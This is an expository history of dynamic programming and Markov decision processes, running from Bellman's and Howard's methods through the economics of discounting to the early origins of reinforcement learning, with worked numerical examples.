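Most of Bellman's equations had no neat solution like the ratio rule, so he had to approximate. One way was value iteration, which starts with a guess at the values. Bellman preferred to start with a guess at the policy, which he called approximation in policy space, because a practical person usually has some idea of a reasonable policy even without knowing what it is worth.

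For the gold mines, a crude first policy is to work only Anaconda. Its value is 54.5 units, because the value c of each unit of gold must satisfy c = 0.8 × (0.3 + 0.7c). Putting the values for this policy into the right-hand side of the equation shows that starting with Bonanza would be better, with a value of 0.9 × (15 + 54.5), or about 62.6. The next two rounds raise the value to 66.8 and then 68.5, and later rounds approach 73.0.

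Bellman showed in 1954 that estimates produced in this way never fall from one round to the next. Each is also the value of a plan the owner could carry out, by following the improved choices for a few operations and then going back to Anaconda. The owner can therefore stop calculating at any point and have a usable plan. This is not guaranteed with an arbitrary guess at the values, which may be more gold than any policy could produce.

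Bellman was slow to see how widely dynamic programming applied. He had developed it for problems involving chance, and was using the calculus of variations for control problems, such as returning a machine to its resting position as fast as possible. Each small change in a problem required a new solution. He eventually realized that an engineer also needs a policy, which says what to do in each state with a given amount of time left, and later wrote that he should have seen this several years earlier. His book *Dynamic Programming* (1957) covers both kinds of problem. Its eleven chapters begin with resource allocation and include inventories, production bottlenecks, the calculus of variations and games. The last is on Markovian decision processes, the subject of a paper he published the same year.

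### The curse of dimensionality

A policy saves the planner from fixing every future choice in advance, but the planner still has to find the best decision for each state, and there may be far too many states. In the 1957 book, Bellman used "the curse of dimensionality" for the way this work grows with the number of variables. Suppose a planner records the gold in each mine on a scale with 100 levels. Two mines then have 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible states, three have a million, six have a trillion, and ten have 10²⁰. A computer that processed a million states per second would take about 12 days to go through every state once for six mines, and about three million years for ten. A coarser scale with ten levels would reduce the ten-mine problem to ten billion states, but the planner could no longer distinguish a mine with 61 units from one with 69.

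The curse therefore depends much more on the number of mines than on the number of stages. Each additional mine multiplies the number of states by 100, while doubling the number of stages only doubles the work. A special rule can sometimes avoid the problem. With ten separate mines, the owner only needs to calculate ten ratios and choose the largest. But in Karlin and Shapiro's counterexample, which had only two mines, one additional choice made the rule unreliable. Without such a rule, the planner has to approximate or leave something out of the state.

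### What the models presuppose

In his autobiography, Bellman listed the assumptions people make when they use the calculus of variations to control something. They assume that they have cause and effect under control and know the objective and how long the process will last. They also assume that they know what to observe and can measure the state as accurately as they like.

He was describing the older method, but basic dynamic programming relaxes these assumptions only slightly. The owner of the gold mines doesn't know when the machine will break, but does know the exact chance of it at each operation. The other assumptions still hold, so the owner knows how much gold each success will bring, wants only gold, and can see how much is left. By contrast, the planners of a bomber force would have to find out what one strike had destroyed before using the rule to choose the next target.

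Bellman wrote that none of these assumptions holds everywhere in the real world. People often asked him why mathematics and computers could not solve society's important problems. He answered that nobody knew how to describe complex systems involving people, predict the consequences of decisions, or even state the objectives with reasonable precision. He started with processes that involved no chance and relaxed the assumptions in stages, first allowing random events whose probabilities the planner knows.

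## Who was the decision maker in operations research?

Bellman's mine owners and machine operators face chance but no opponent. Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician, had published a more general model in 1953. In his stochastic games, two players choose at the same time in each state. Their choices determine the reward that one player gains and the other loses, and the probability of each possible next state. Solan and Vieille (2015) describe this in *Stochastic games* as the first general dynamic model of a game.

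Suppose a smuggler lands goods each night at one of two coves, and a customs officer watches one of them. If they choose the same cove, the smuggler gains nothing and the game ends. If they choose different coves, the smuggler gains 10, and the game continues the next night with probability 0.9. Each should choose a cove at random every night, because the other could exploit any pattern. The smuggler's expected total gain, V, is then half of 10 + 0.9V, or about 9.1.

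Shapley proved that both players always have a best strategy that depends only on the current state. He assumed that play is certain to end. A later paper, *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games*, extended the theory to games that never end.

Neyman points out in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games* that an MDP is a stochastic game with a single player. A player also faces an MDP if everyone else uses a fixed strategy. If the officer watches the east cove on 70 percent of nights whatever happens, the officer is part of the smuggler's environment, like the weather. The smuggler should then always use the west cove, and V rises to 18.9.

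### Which customers should get a catalog?

Bellman named the one-player model in 1957, in his paper on the factory machine. Ronald Howard, then a doctoral student at MIT, found a much better way to solve it. *Engineering Good Decisions* (Abbas, Horvitz and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Howard had met Bellman and wanted to find policies that were best over the long run. His official adviser, Philip Morse, liked mathematical elegance, but George Kimball, who actually advised him, preferred practical problems. Howard and Kimball worked together on projects for the consulting firm Arthur D. Little. Howard presented his results in his thesis, *Studies in discrete dynamic programming* (1958), and his book *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* followed in 1960.

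By the usual account, the method grew out of a problem at the mail-order company Sears, Roebuck, which had to decide which customers to send its catalog to. Howard could not publish that work at the time, so the book used a toymaker and a taxi driver as examples instead. Sears was a likely client, since Arthur D. Little had recruited it around 1949 to test whether operations research could help industry.

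*Dynamic Catalog Mailing Policies* (Simester, Sun and Tsitsiklis, 2006) explains why the problem needs an MDP. Catalog companies usually mail to the customers most likely to order from the next catalog. Suppose a catalog costs 1 to send and an order brings a profit of 20. Mailing to a customer with a 3 percent chance of ordering then has an expected loss of 0.4. But if the catalog also raises the chance of an order in the next period by three percentage points, that adds 0.6 to the expected profit, or 0.54 when discounted with γ = 0.9, and the company should send it.

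In their model, the state is a group of customers with similar histories, the actions are to mail or not to mail, and the reward is the profit on orders minus the cost of mailing. They estimated the transition probabilities from a company's records, which was possible only because the company had not always treated similar customers the same way. It mailed to 59 percent of its customers in each period on average, but to 93 percent of some of the most valuable groups and 9 percent of some of the least valuable. If it had never mailed to one kind of customer, its records could not have shown how those customers would respond. A large field test supported the model but showed room for improvement.

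### Policy iteration

Value iteration starts with a guess at the values and improves it in rounds. For the machine that wears out, it finds the best policy by the third round but takes more than 60 rounds to get the values within 0.1 of the true ones.

Howard's method, policy iteration, starts with a policy and works out its full value before changing it:

1. Choose any policy.
2. Find the value of every state if the decision maker follows that policy forever.
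3. In each state, use these values to compare the actions, and switch to a better one if there is one.
4. If anything changed, go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

In the machine example, with γ = 0.9, the owner starts with the policy of never repairing. Under that policy, a good machine is worth 61.4 and a worn one 40. Repairing a worn machine once is worth 50.3, so the owner should switch to repairing.

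The figure of 50.3 assumes the owner repairs the machine once and never again. But if one repair is worthwhile, so is another the next time the machine wears out. Allowing two repairs raises the value of a worn machine to 56.2, and allowing three raises it to 59.7. Step 2 finds the limit of this series directly by solving the equations for an owner who always repairs, which gives 77.1 for a good machine and 64.4 for a worn one. Running a worn machine for one more step is then worth only 62.0, so repairing is still better. A good machine has only one action, so there is nothing left to change, and the calculation stops.

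The method always finds a best policy if the numbers of states and actions are finite. Every switch leads to a better policy, so the calculation never returns to an earlier one and must eventually stop. When no switch helps, the values satisfy the Bellman equation, which has only one solution.

Bellman's approximation in policy space also began with a policy, but each round looked only one step further ahead. Howard's rounds take more work, because step 2 requires solving a set of equations, one for each state, but the method usually needs few rounds. In 1961 Bellman called this the most important method of successive approximation. Blackwell, who had worked on stopping rules with Arrow, wrote that Howard's "excellent book" had solved the discounted problem. The case without discounting (γ = 1) is substantially harder, and Blackwell took it somewhat further than Howard had.

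### The toymaker and the taxi driver

Howard's toymaker has a toy that is either popular or unpopular. A popular toy brings in 6 a week on average and has a 50 percent chance of still being popular the next week. Advertising cuts the income to 4 but raises that chance to 80 percent. An unpopular toy loses 3 a week and has a 40 percent chance of being followed by a popular one. Research raises the loss to 5 and the chance to 70 percent. A toymaker who looks only one week ahead does neither and earns an average of 1 a week. One who advertises when the toy is popular and does research when it is unpopular earns an average of 2.

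There is no discounting here, so the total grows without limit and cannot serve as the value of a state. Howard used two quantities instead. The gain, g, is the average reward per step over the long run. The relative value, v(s), measures how much better it is to start in one state than in another. For a given policy they satisfy

g + v(s) = r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

with v set to zero in one state.

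The taxi driver works in three towns. The University of Texas reproduces Howard's statement of the problem, in which the driver can cruise for passengers, wait at a cab stand or wait for a radio call, though town B has no radio service. The reward is the income from the next trip minus expenses. These are its average values, calculated from the data in the University of Iowa's *MDP* notes:

| Town | Cruise | Cab stand | Radio call |
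|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2.75 | 4.25 |
| B | 16 | 15 | – |
| C | 7 | 4 | 4.5 |

Cruising pays best on the next trip in every town, and a driver who always cruises makes an average of 9.2 per trip. Under this policy, being in town B is worth 7.5 more than being in town C, and being in town A is worth 1.3 more than being in C. Passengers from B's cab stand stay in B seven times out of eight, so waiting there is worth 15 plus about 6.6 for the driver's next position. Cruising in B is worth 16 plus only 0.7, because those trips never end in B. The driver should therefore switch to the stand in B, and also in C, where three passengers in four go to B. This raises the average to 13.15. In the next round, the driver switches to the stand in A too, which raises the average to 13.34, and no further change improves it.

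This policy earns the most per trip, but the Iowa notes point out that Howard did not account for how long trips last. If the average trip from a cab stand, including the wait, took more than about 1.45 times as long as a cruising trip, a driver who always cruised would earn more per hour.

Howard (1964), in *Research in Semi-Markovian Decision Structures*, let the time between one state and the next vary, and measured gain per unit of time. He wrote that practical problems had forced him to generalize the model repeatedly. One of his examples is a store that orders Q items whenever it sells out. Each order costs A, keeping an item in stock costs r per unit of time, and customers buy λ items per unit of time. The average cost is lowest when

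Q = √(2λA/r)

Inventory planning already had a well-known formula for how much to order at a time. Under this formula, a store that sells 100 items a year, pays 8 per order and pays 1 a year to store each item should order 40 at a time.

### Client, researcher and clerk

In Howard's taxi example, the driver keeps the money and drives the car, while Howard only had to calculate the policy. In practice, the work was usually divided among more people.

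Klein's *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies* describes the research on production planning that the Air Force and the Navy paid for at the Carnegie Institute of Technology's business school in the early 1950s. The clients wanted rules for setting the production rate, the size of the workforce and the level of stocks. A middle manager had to be able to set up the rule in a few hours with a desk calculator, and an employee with no mathematical training then had to be able to recalculate it in five minutes once a month. Each team included someone from the company who was partly responsible for improving the operation.

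| Problem | Who chose the reward | Who worked out the policy | Who was to carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxicab | The driver, in effect | Howard | The driver |
| Catalogs | The researchers, using the company's profit | The researchers | The company |
| Production at Carnegie | The researchers, for a client | The researchers, then a manager | A clerk, once a month |
| Reservoirs | Massé, using coal saved | Engineers using Massé's method | Managers of the electricity network |
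| Factory machine | Bellman, using cost per item | Bellman | The operator |

Klein says that the researchers had to specify the client's objective as well as solve the problem, and ease of calculation affected what they specified. Herbert Simon, a professor at Carnegie, started with a convenient method of solution and worked backward to the objective that would make it optimal, a quadratic cost function. With quadratic costs, a planner can treat the average forecast of demand as if it were certain and ignore the rest of the distribution.

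A quadratic cost function is convenient, but it treats a shortage as exactly as bad as a surplus of the same size. Suppose demand is equally likely to be 80 or 120, and the cost is the square of the difference between production and demand. The best plan is to produce 100. A manager who would lose an important customer by running short should produce more, but would need a different cost function to justify it.

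Puterman and Chan (2021) write in *Examples and Applications* that the penalty for running out of stock is the hardest cost to determine, even for a modern inventory manager, because it includes lost goodwill. They suggest the manager could instead set a target, such as filling 95 percent of orders from stock. More generally, they say that analysts may have to work out the rewards with the decision maker.

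Benjamin Recht's book *The Irrational Decision* (2026) is about which decisions suit mathematical optimization. According to a review by Kun (2026), Recht requires that the objective be clear, measurable and stable, that people can express the problem as optimization, and that those affected accept a mathematical answer as good enough. Recht also wants people to keep the power to change rules that no longer serve them. Catalog profits easily meet the first condition. Customers might not agree that profit is all that matters, but nobody needed their agreement to run the model. Kun largely accepts the argument but objects that it has little to do with computers, because Recht's examples of failure could have happened with pencil and paper. The Carnegie rules fit that objection, since a clerk could apply them with very little equipment.

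Dynamic programming became a standard research subject. In a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare, a professor recalls that for at least 20 years after 1960 it seemed as if half the doctoral theses in control and operations research were about it. How often companies used the results is less clear. In *The communities of sequential decision problems*, Powell calls the table of transition probabilities "almost never computable" in real applications, because the state usually consists of many quantities that vary continuously. Powell's work on allocating resources kept Bellman's framework but approximated the future value of resources.

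### People who choose for themselves

The record so far supports the view that the MDP was a planner's tool, though the language is less consistent. Blackwell wrote that "we" receive the income, and Howard in 1964 wrote of what "the system" earns. QuantEcon's *Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter by two economists, uses the term "a controller". Shapley's players had opposing interests from the start, and nobody was planning for both.

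Economists later used the method to describe people's decisions rather than to advise decision makers. Klein traces how models developed for military and industrial planning entered macroeconomics, where by the 1970s economists were describing individuals as collections of decision rules. In a related approach, researchers use an MDP to describe people's choices. They observe what people do, assume that it is the best policy for them, and search for the rewards that would make it so.

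In a 1998 study of catalog mailing, Gönül and Shi treated customers as decision makers as well as part of the company's environment. They modeled 530 customers of a retailer of durable household goods, assuming that the customers liked receiving catalogs, understood the company's mailing policy, and considered how a purchase would affect their chances of receiving more. Simester and colleagues doubt that customers did this. Gönül and Shi concluded that a better policy could raise the company's profits by about 16 percent, so they were crediting customers with a skill that the company lacked. Customers also had little chance of working out a policy that the company kept changing to run tests.

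Puterman and Chan's examples include a model of lions hunting. Nobody gives a lion a policy to carry out, and the biologist has to assume what the reward is. The model may predict when a lion will hunt, but accurate predictions would not show that the lion calculates anything.

Bellman himself went beyond fixed plans for known processes in a 1956 paper on choosing repeatedly between two options, one with a known chance of success and one with an unknown chance. Suppose the known option succeeds half the time, and the unknown one is equally likely to have any chance of success from 0 to 1. The two are equally good for a single try, but with two tries it is better to start with the unknown option. If it succeeds, its estimated chance of success rises to two thirds and the decision maker should use it again, while if it fails, the estimate falls to one third and the decision maker should switch.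 The expected number of successes is 0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1/2, or about 1.08, compared with 1 for using the known option twice.

Bellman called such processes adaptive and wrote a book about them, *Adaptive Control Processes* (1961). The state includes the record of successes and failures, so a planner can still work out the whole policy in advance and write it as a table. Somebody still has to choose the reward and the starting probabilities. But the person or machine following the table will behave differently after different experiences, without new instructions from the planner.

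## Why is later reward discounted exponentially?

Discounting is exponential when each step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by the same number, γ. The Navy's inventory planners took that number from the market rate of interest. In Bellman's gold-mining problem, the machine's chance of surviving reduced the weight of later gold in a similar way. Economists had been arguing about the formula since the 1920s. Their work explains why exponential discounting suits dynamic programming, but it is much less useful for choosing γ.

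### Ramsey's objection

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, asked in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) how much of its income a nation should save. He gave later enjoyments the same weight as earlier ones, because he thought discounting them was "ethically indefensible" and came merely from a weak imagination.

This left Ramsey with a mathematical problem. If a nation lasts forever, many plans give an infinite total of enjoyment, and those totals can't be ranked. He therefore assumed that there is a highest obtainable level of enjoyment, which he called bliss, and looked for the plan with the smallest total shortfall from it. The total shortfall is finite if the nation reaches bliss, or approaches it quickly enough.

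In Ramsey's example, bliss is 8 units of enjoyment a year, and a family with an income of £500 should spend £200 and save £300. Spending £200 gives 3 units, so the family is 5 units short of bliss. If it spent one pound more, it would reach every later stage about 1/300 of a year late and so lose 5/300, or 1/60, of a unit. The extra pound would also add about 1/60 of a unit, so the gain and the loss balance. Ramsey admitted that saving 60 percent of income was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

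He also worked out what would happen if enjoyment were discounted at a constant rate, for example losing half its weight every hundred years. He argued that only a constant rate is consistent with every generation having the same preferences. If people in 1928 discounted the next fifty years at a high rate and later years at a low one, they would use the low rate to compare enjoyment in 2000 with enjoyment in 2050. People alive in 2000 would use the high rate for the same comparison and might disagree.

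In an earlier after-dinner talk, Ramsey had seemed more willing to discount the future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) suggests this may be because the talk was about his personal discount rate and the paper was about the rate a society should use.

### Samuelson's formula

The American economist Paul Samuelson published the standard formula in a short article, *A Note on Measurement of Utility*, in 1937. In modern notation, the value of consuming c₁ now, c₂ in the next period and so on is

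u(c₁) + u(c₂)/(1 + ρ) + u(c₃)/(1 + ρ)² + …

Here u(c) is the utility of consuming c in one period, and ρ is the discount rate. The discount factor γ is 1/(1 + ρ), so a rate of about 11 percent per period gives a γ of 0.9.

According to Fievet's *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (2021), Samuelson was mainly trying to measure how much an extra unit of income is worth to a person. Suppose someone discounts at 10 percent a year, earns 5 percent interest, and chooses to spend 100 this year and 90 next year. If that is the best plan, an extra unit must be worth 1.10/1.05 times as much to this person, or about 4.8 percent more, when spending is 90 than when it is 100.

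Samuelson assumed a constant discount rate for simplicity. He wrote that it was "completely arbitrary" to suppose that people maximize a sum of discounted utilities, and he denied that this kind of utility had any connection to welfare. Economists nevertheless adopted the model both to describe behavior and to judge public policies. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) attributes the model's success largely to its simplicity and its resemblance to the compound interest formula, since there was no evidence that people behaved this way. Samuelson's single discount rate represents all the motives that earlier economists had discussed, including the uncertainty of life, the pain of self-denial and the wish to leave money to one's children.

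### Koopmans's axioms

The economist Tjalling Koopmans looked for basic assumptions that would lead to discounting. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (Koopmans, 1960), someone ranks programs, each of which specifies what they will consume in every period of an infinite future. Koopmans made five assumptions about the utility function that represents this ranking:

- A slight change in a program does not change its utility drastically.
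- Changing only the first period can make a program better or worse.
- The ranking of options for the first period does not depend on what comes later, and the ranking of later options does not depend on the first period.
- If two programs have the same first period, removing it and moving everything else forward by one period does not change their ranking.
- There is a best program and a worst one.

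The fourth is Koopmans's stationarity axiom. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* illustrates it with apples. Someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow must also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31 days. The person has both preferences today, and the axiom alone does not determine what they will want once the 30 days have passed.

These assumptions do not yet give Samuelson's sum. As Becker and Boyd (2002), in *Recursive Utility*, explain, they give a more general form:

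V(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = W(u(x₁), V(x₂, x₃, …))

The value of a program depends only on the utility of its first period and the value of the rest, which a function W combines. In Samuelson's model W is u(x₁) + γV(x₂, x₃, …), which has the same form as the Bellman equation, but other functions also satisfy the axioms. In one of Becker and Boyd's examples, the future counts for less when present consumption is higher. Dynamic programming can handle such cases too, because it needs some way to relate a problem's value to the value of what remains, and a constant γ is only the simplest.

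To derive the discounted sum, Koopmans also had to assume that preferences over the first two periods do not depend on what happens later. For example, someone who prefers a feast today and a plain dinner tomorrow to two ordinary dinners must still prefer it whatever they expect to eat from the third day on. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008) show in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* that this condition and Koopmans's stationarity axiom are the central assumptions behind the formula. They also repaired his proof, in which he had not specified which programs the ranking covered and had unintentionally ruled out utility without an upper limit.

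Together, the two conditions make the value of a program a weighted sum over all periods. Koopmans's stationarity axiom requires the trade-off between the second and third periods to be the same as between the first and second, and likewise for later periods. Each period's weight is therefore the same fraction, γ, of the previous period's weight.

The discount factor γ has to be less than 1 because the future is infinite. With γ = 1, even a tiny improvement in every period would add up to an infinite gain and justify any loss to the first generation. With γ = 0.9, a gain of 1 in every period from the next one on is worth 9 now, so it cannot justify a loss of 10. HET Website presents this as an ethical argument for discounting. Ramsey's method avoids the problem without discounting, but only if there is a limit to enjoyment and the nation can get close to it.

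Koopmans didn't think treating periods as independent was very realistic. Samuelson had pointed out in 1952 that the wine someone drank yesterday may affect their choice between wine and milk today. An MDP can handle this by including yesterday's wine in the state.

### Why plans come apart

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether someone who chooses the best plan today will still want to follow it later if nothing unexpected happens. He proved that, when the weight of a future reward depends only on how far away it is, the person will always want to keep to the plan only if the weight falls by the same proportion in each period. Ramsey had made a similar argument about generations. Strotz also considered what people do when their weights don't fall this way.

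Suppose someone weights a reward by 1/(1 + delay in days). This is hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight falls steeply at first and then more slowly. The person can choose between a reward of 50 on day ten and a reward of 100 on day twelve. The table compares their choices with those of someone who discounts exponentially with γ = 0.7 per day.

| Weights | Date of choice | Value of 50 | Value of 100 | Preferred |
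|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | Day 0 | 4.5 | 7.7 | 100 |
| Hyperbolic | Day 10 | 50 | 33.3 | 50 |
| Exponential | Day 0 | 1.41 | 1.38 | 50 |
| Exponential | Day 10 | 50 | 49 | 50 |

The hyperbolic discounter plans to wait for the 100 but switches to the 50 when it is less than a day away. The exponential discounter multiplies both values by the same factor for each day that passes, so their order never changes. With a γ above about 0.71, the exponential discounter would prefer the 100 on both dates.

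This reversal is also a problem for the Bellman equation. On day 0 the best plan is to wait, but someone working backward from day ten finds that they will take the 50. The later part of the best plan is no longer best when its time comes, so the principle of optimality fails. No single value function can go on both sides of the equation either, because the value placed today on the rest of the plan is not a fixed multiple of the value it will have tomorrow.

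Strotz described two ways to deal with such reversals. One is to restrict future choices, for example by joining a savings club that makes it hard to withdraw money. Strotz had his own salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. The other is to consider only plans that one will follow. Suppose that on day 0 the person in the table can give up the later choice in exchange for a guaranteed 70 on day 11, which is worth 5.8 on day 0. Someone who expects to wait for the 100 will refuse, but someone who knows they will take the 50, worth only 4.5 then, should accept.

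If weights can depend on the date, non-exponential ones can also be consistent. For example, a person might care more about champagne on their birthday. This will not cause their preferences to reverse if they give that day the same weight whenever they make the decision.

Strotz saw nothing obviously irrational in non-exponential weights. He supposed that most people are born overvaluing the near future and that parents and society teach them to plan consistently. He also objected to Ramsey's equal weights when a society has a limited stock of goods, because dividing it equally among infinitely many generations would leave each with nothing.

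### How people discount

*Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2019) reviews research on human discounting. Of the 222 publications it found, more than 60 percent used experiments in which people choose between a sum of money now and another sum later. The review cites growing evidence that people systematically reverse their preferences, and that some willingly use commitment devices whose only purpose is to restrict their choices. Both findings are evidence against exponential discounting as a description of behavior.

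It is less clear what should replace exponential discounting. People don't have to spend money when they receive it, so their choices about when to receive it may reveal little about when they want to enjoy it. For example, someone who can borrow at 5 percent should choose 110 next year over 100 today, however impatient they are. They could borrow 100 now, spend it, repay 105 next year and have 5 left over. Cohen and colleagues conclude that researchers still poorly understand the structure of time preferences. In almost all cases, measures of these preferences and of self-control explain less than 5 percent of the differences between people in behavior such as saving.

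Frederick and colleagues found that estimates of the discount rate vary enormously, even within single studies. They also noted that people who depart from exponential discounting do not necessarily regard their choices as mistakes. The model is therefore better supported as a way to keep plans consistent than as an account of how people think.

### Four reasons to discount

People give at least four reasons for discounting, which all lead to the same formula but have different implications for γ.

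Impatience is a preference for having something good sooner, even when waiting involves no risk or expense. Ramsey rejected it as a reason for discounting, at least for a society. A program isn't impatient unless someone builds it that way, though its owner may be. If the rewards stand for benefits to people in different generations, Ramsey's objection applies whether a person or a program makes the decision.

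Interest rates are a reason to discount money. At 5 percent, 100 today can become 105 next year, so 105 next year is worth 100 now. Ramsey warned against confusing this rate with the rate for discounting enjoyment, because an extra pound may be worth more or less to someone whose spending has changed. Interest is a good reason to discount when an inventory program's rewards are a company's profits, but not when rewards are points in a game. Because γ is applied once per step, a rate of 5 percent a year gives a γ of about 0.952 for yearly steps and 0.99987 for daily ones.

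A third reason is that the process may end. Suppose it has a probability 1 − γ of ending after each step and every reward counts fully if it arrives. The reward r₁ is certain, but the process reaches the second step with probability γ and the third with probability γ². The expected total is therefore

r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

If a process continues with probability γ after each step and otherwise ends with no further reward, its expected total reward equals the discounted return. The Bellman equation is also the same, because the future is worth V with probability γ and nothing otherwise. Becker and Boyd show that a constant chance of death has a similar effect in their more general model.

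This applies to a machine as well as to a person. If a factory has a 10 percent chance of closing after each step, γ should be 0.9. But the chance has to be the same at every step and for every action. If some actions make closure more likely, as with Bellman's two mines, the model should include that in the transition probabilities. The two interpretations also give the same return only on average. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.9, the discounted return is always 10. A process with a 10 percent chance of ending after each step also gives a total reward of 10 on average, but one time in ten it ends after the first step with a total of only 1.

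If the chance of ending is constant but unknown, the weights are no longer exponential. With one set of beliefs about that chance, the probability that the process lasts at least t days is 1/(1 + t), the same as the hyperbolic weights above. But someone with these beliefs would not reverse their plan. If the process is still running on day ten, that is evidence that the risk is low, so the weight for a further delay of t days becomes 11/(11 + t). The 100 is then worth about 84.6, so they still wait for it. The reversal in the table happens because the person starts again with the same steep weights every day.

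The last reason for discounting is to keep the sum of rewards finite. This applies to any calculation with an infinite horizon and rewards that do not die out. Finiteness requires only that γ be less than 1, so it can't justify choosing 0.9 over 0.99. Discounting also has alternatives, such as Howard's average reward per step.

The reasons can apply together. With yearly steps, interest of 5 percent and a 10 percent chance of closing give a γ of 0.9/1.05, or about 0.857. Someone who saw only this γ could not tell how much of the discounting came from each. Even a γ chosen just for mathematical convenience can change which policy is best. In the first example, repairing the worn machine is best only if γ is above about 0.68.

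## How did a planning tool become a model of a learning agent?

The methods of Bellman and Howard need the probability of each outcome before the calculation can start, and even Bellman's adaptive processes need starting probabilities. During the 1980s a few computer scientists wrote programs that didn't need these probabilities. The programs acted, observed what happened and adjusted. In March 2025 the Association for Computing Machinery announced that two of these scientists, Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, had won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing.

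Sutton and Barto's history of reinforcement learning describes three threads that came together in the late 1980s. Trial-and-error learning came from animal psychology. Optimal control, which includes dynamic programming, mostly involved no learning. Temporal-difference methods, a less distinct thread, learn to predict by comparing successive predictions. Papers from the time largely support this account, although two researchers had already combined parts of these threads in 1977.

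### Trial and error

In 1911 the psychologist Edward Thorndike stated the law of effect. When a situation recurs, an animal is more likely to repeat its earlier response if satisfaction followed it, and less likely if discomfort did.

Computer scientists took up the idea early. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning: Connections, Surprises, Challenges*, recounts that Alan Turing sketched a "pleasure-pain system" in 1948. When the design didn't specify an action, the machine would choose one at random, then keep that choice if pleasure followed and cancel it if pain followed. Marvin Minsky described an analog network that learned from reward in his 1954 doctoral thesis. In 1961 he named the main difficulty, the credit assignment problem. For example, a player who loses a board game after forty moves has to work out which moves caused the loss.

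Barto argues that most researchers then lost sight of this kind of learning while believing they were studying it. In supervised learning, a teacher supplies the correct answer, and the program adjusts its own answer to be closer to it. A reward only evaluates what the program did. A teacher would tell the operator of a worn machine to repair it, whereas a reward of −5 after a repair doesn't show what running the machine would have earned. In 1960, Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff compared their early supervised method to a boss looking for a better worker by trial and error, but by Barto's definition the method was error correction.

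Donald Michie was one of the exceptions. In 1968 he and R. A. Chambers described BOXES, a program that learned by trial and error to balance a pole. Michie also wrote about saving a calculation's result so a program can look it up later. Barto sees trial-and-error learning as search combined with this kind of memory. Dynamic programming stores and reuses results in the same way.

Barto came to the subject in the late 1970s through A. Harry Klopf, a physiologist working for the US Air Force. Klopf had suggested that each neuron in the brain is a hedonist that tries to increase a local equivalent of pleasure and reduce a local equivalent of pain. Barto joined a project at the University of Massachusetts, Amherst, to judge whether the idea was new and worth pursuing. Sutton later joined as a graduate student, and they decided that it was both.

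### An actor and a critic

Barto, Sutton and Anderson returned to Michie's task in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (1983). In this task, a program pushes a cart to keep a hinged pole upright. The only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell too far or the cart hit the end of its track (Barto, Sutton and Watkins, *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*, 1989). By then the program might have made hundreds of pushes.

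The system had an actor, which held the policy and chose the pushes, and a critic, which learned to predict failure. The critic's predictions gave the actor feedback after every push, rather than only when the pole fell.

Suppose that failure brings a reward of −1, every other step brings 0, and γ is 0.95. The pole is leaning, and the critic estimates the value of this state at −0.5. The actor pushes left, and the pole moves to a position with an estimated value of −0.2. The difference between what the critic now expects and what it expected before is

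0 + 0.95 × (−0.2) − (−0.5) = 0.31

The push turned out better than expected, so the actor becomes more likely to push left in the earlier state, and the critic raises its estimate for that state. Both changes happen without a failure and without anyone telling the program which push was correct.

### Learning from the next prediction

In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, Sutton (1988) studied the critic's method separately, as a general way to learn predictions. His example is a forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. The conventional method waits until Saturday and then corrects each prediction. A temporal-difference (TD) method corrects Monday's prediction on Tuesday. If the forecaster gave a 50 percent chance of rain on Monday and gives 75 percent on Tuesday, the method raises the prediction for days like Monday.

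Learning from a later prediction can work better than learning from the real outcome, even when that outcome is only a few days away. Suppose Monday had an unfamiliar pattern of clouds, Tuesday was a familiar kind of day that leads to a wet Saturday three times in four, and this Saturday was dry. The conventional method counts the dry Saturday as the only evidence about Monday's clouds. The TD method moves the prediction for such clouds towards a 75 percent chance of a wet Saturday, using what the forecaster has already learned about days like Tuesday. The advantage depends on the later prediction being reasonably good, which it may not be early in learning.

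For a value function, the simplest TD rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The arrow means "becomes", and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far each correction goes. The part in brackets is the TD error, which was 0.31 for the pole. Sutton also applied each correction to earlier predictions, weighting a prediction made k steps earlier by λᵏ. With λ = 0, only the latest prediction changes. With λ = 1 and a linear predictor, the corrections over a whole sequence add up to the same total as in the conventional method.

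Arthur Samuel's checkers program had used a similar method in 1959, as Sutton acknowledged. Barto has found no publication in which either Samuel or Bellman cites the other. Even in his 1988 paper, Sutton mentions dynamic programming only in passing.

### An animal inside an MDP

Christopher Watkins made the connection. In Royal Holloway's *Turing Award 2025*, he recalls leaving Cambridge in 1985, after failing to formalize Jean Piaget's theories of how intelligence develops in children, and taking a job at Philips Research Laboratories. At a 1987 workshop in California, he got bored during a talk and interrupted to ask whether the speaker had done any work on animal learning. Sutton liked the question and gave him some papers, including the one on pole balancing.

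Watkins read it over and over on the flight home and felt sure that some theory must explain why such a simple algorithm worked. He learned about MDPs from *Applied Dynamic Programming*, a 1962 book by Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus that he found in the small, slightly outdated Philips library.

Bellman and Dreyfus assumed that the planner knew the whole MDP. Watkins imagined a small animal living inside one without knowing its structure. The animal would observe a state, choose an action, receive a reward and move to the next state. Watkins asked whether it could learn the best policy and how much it would have to remember.

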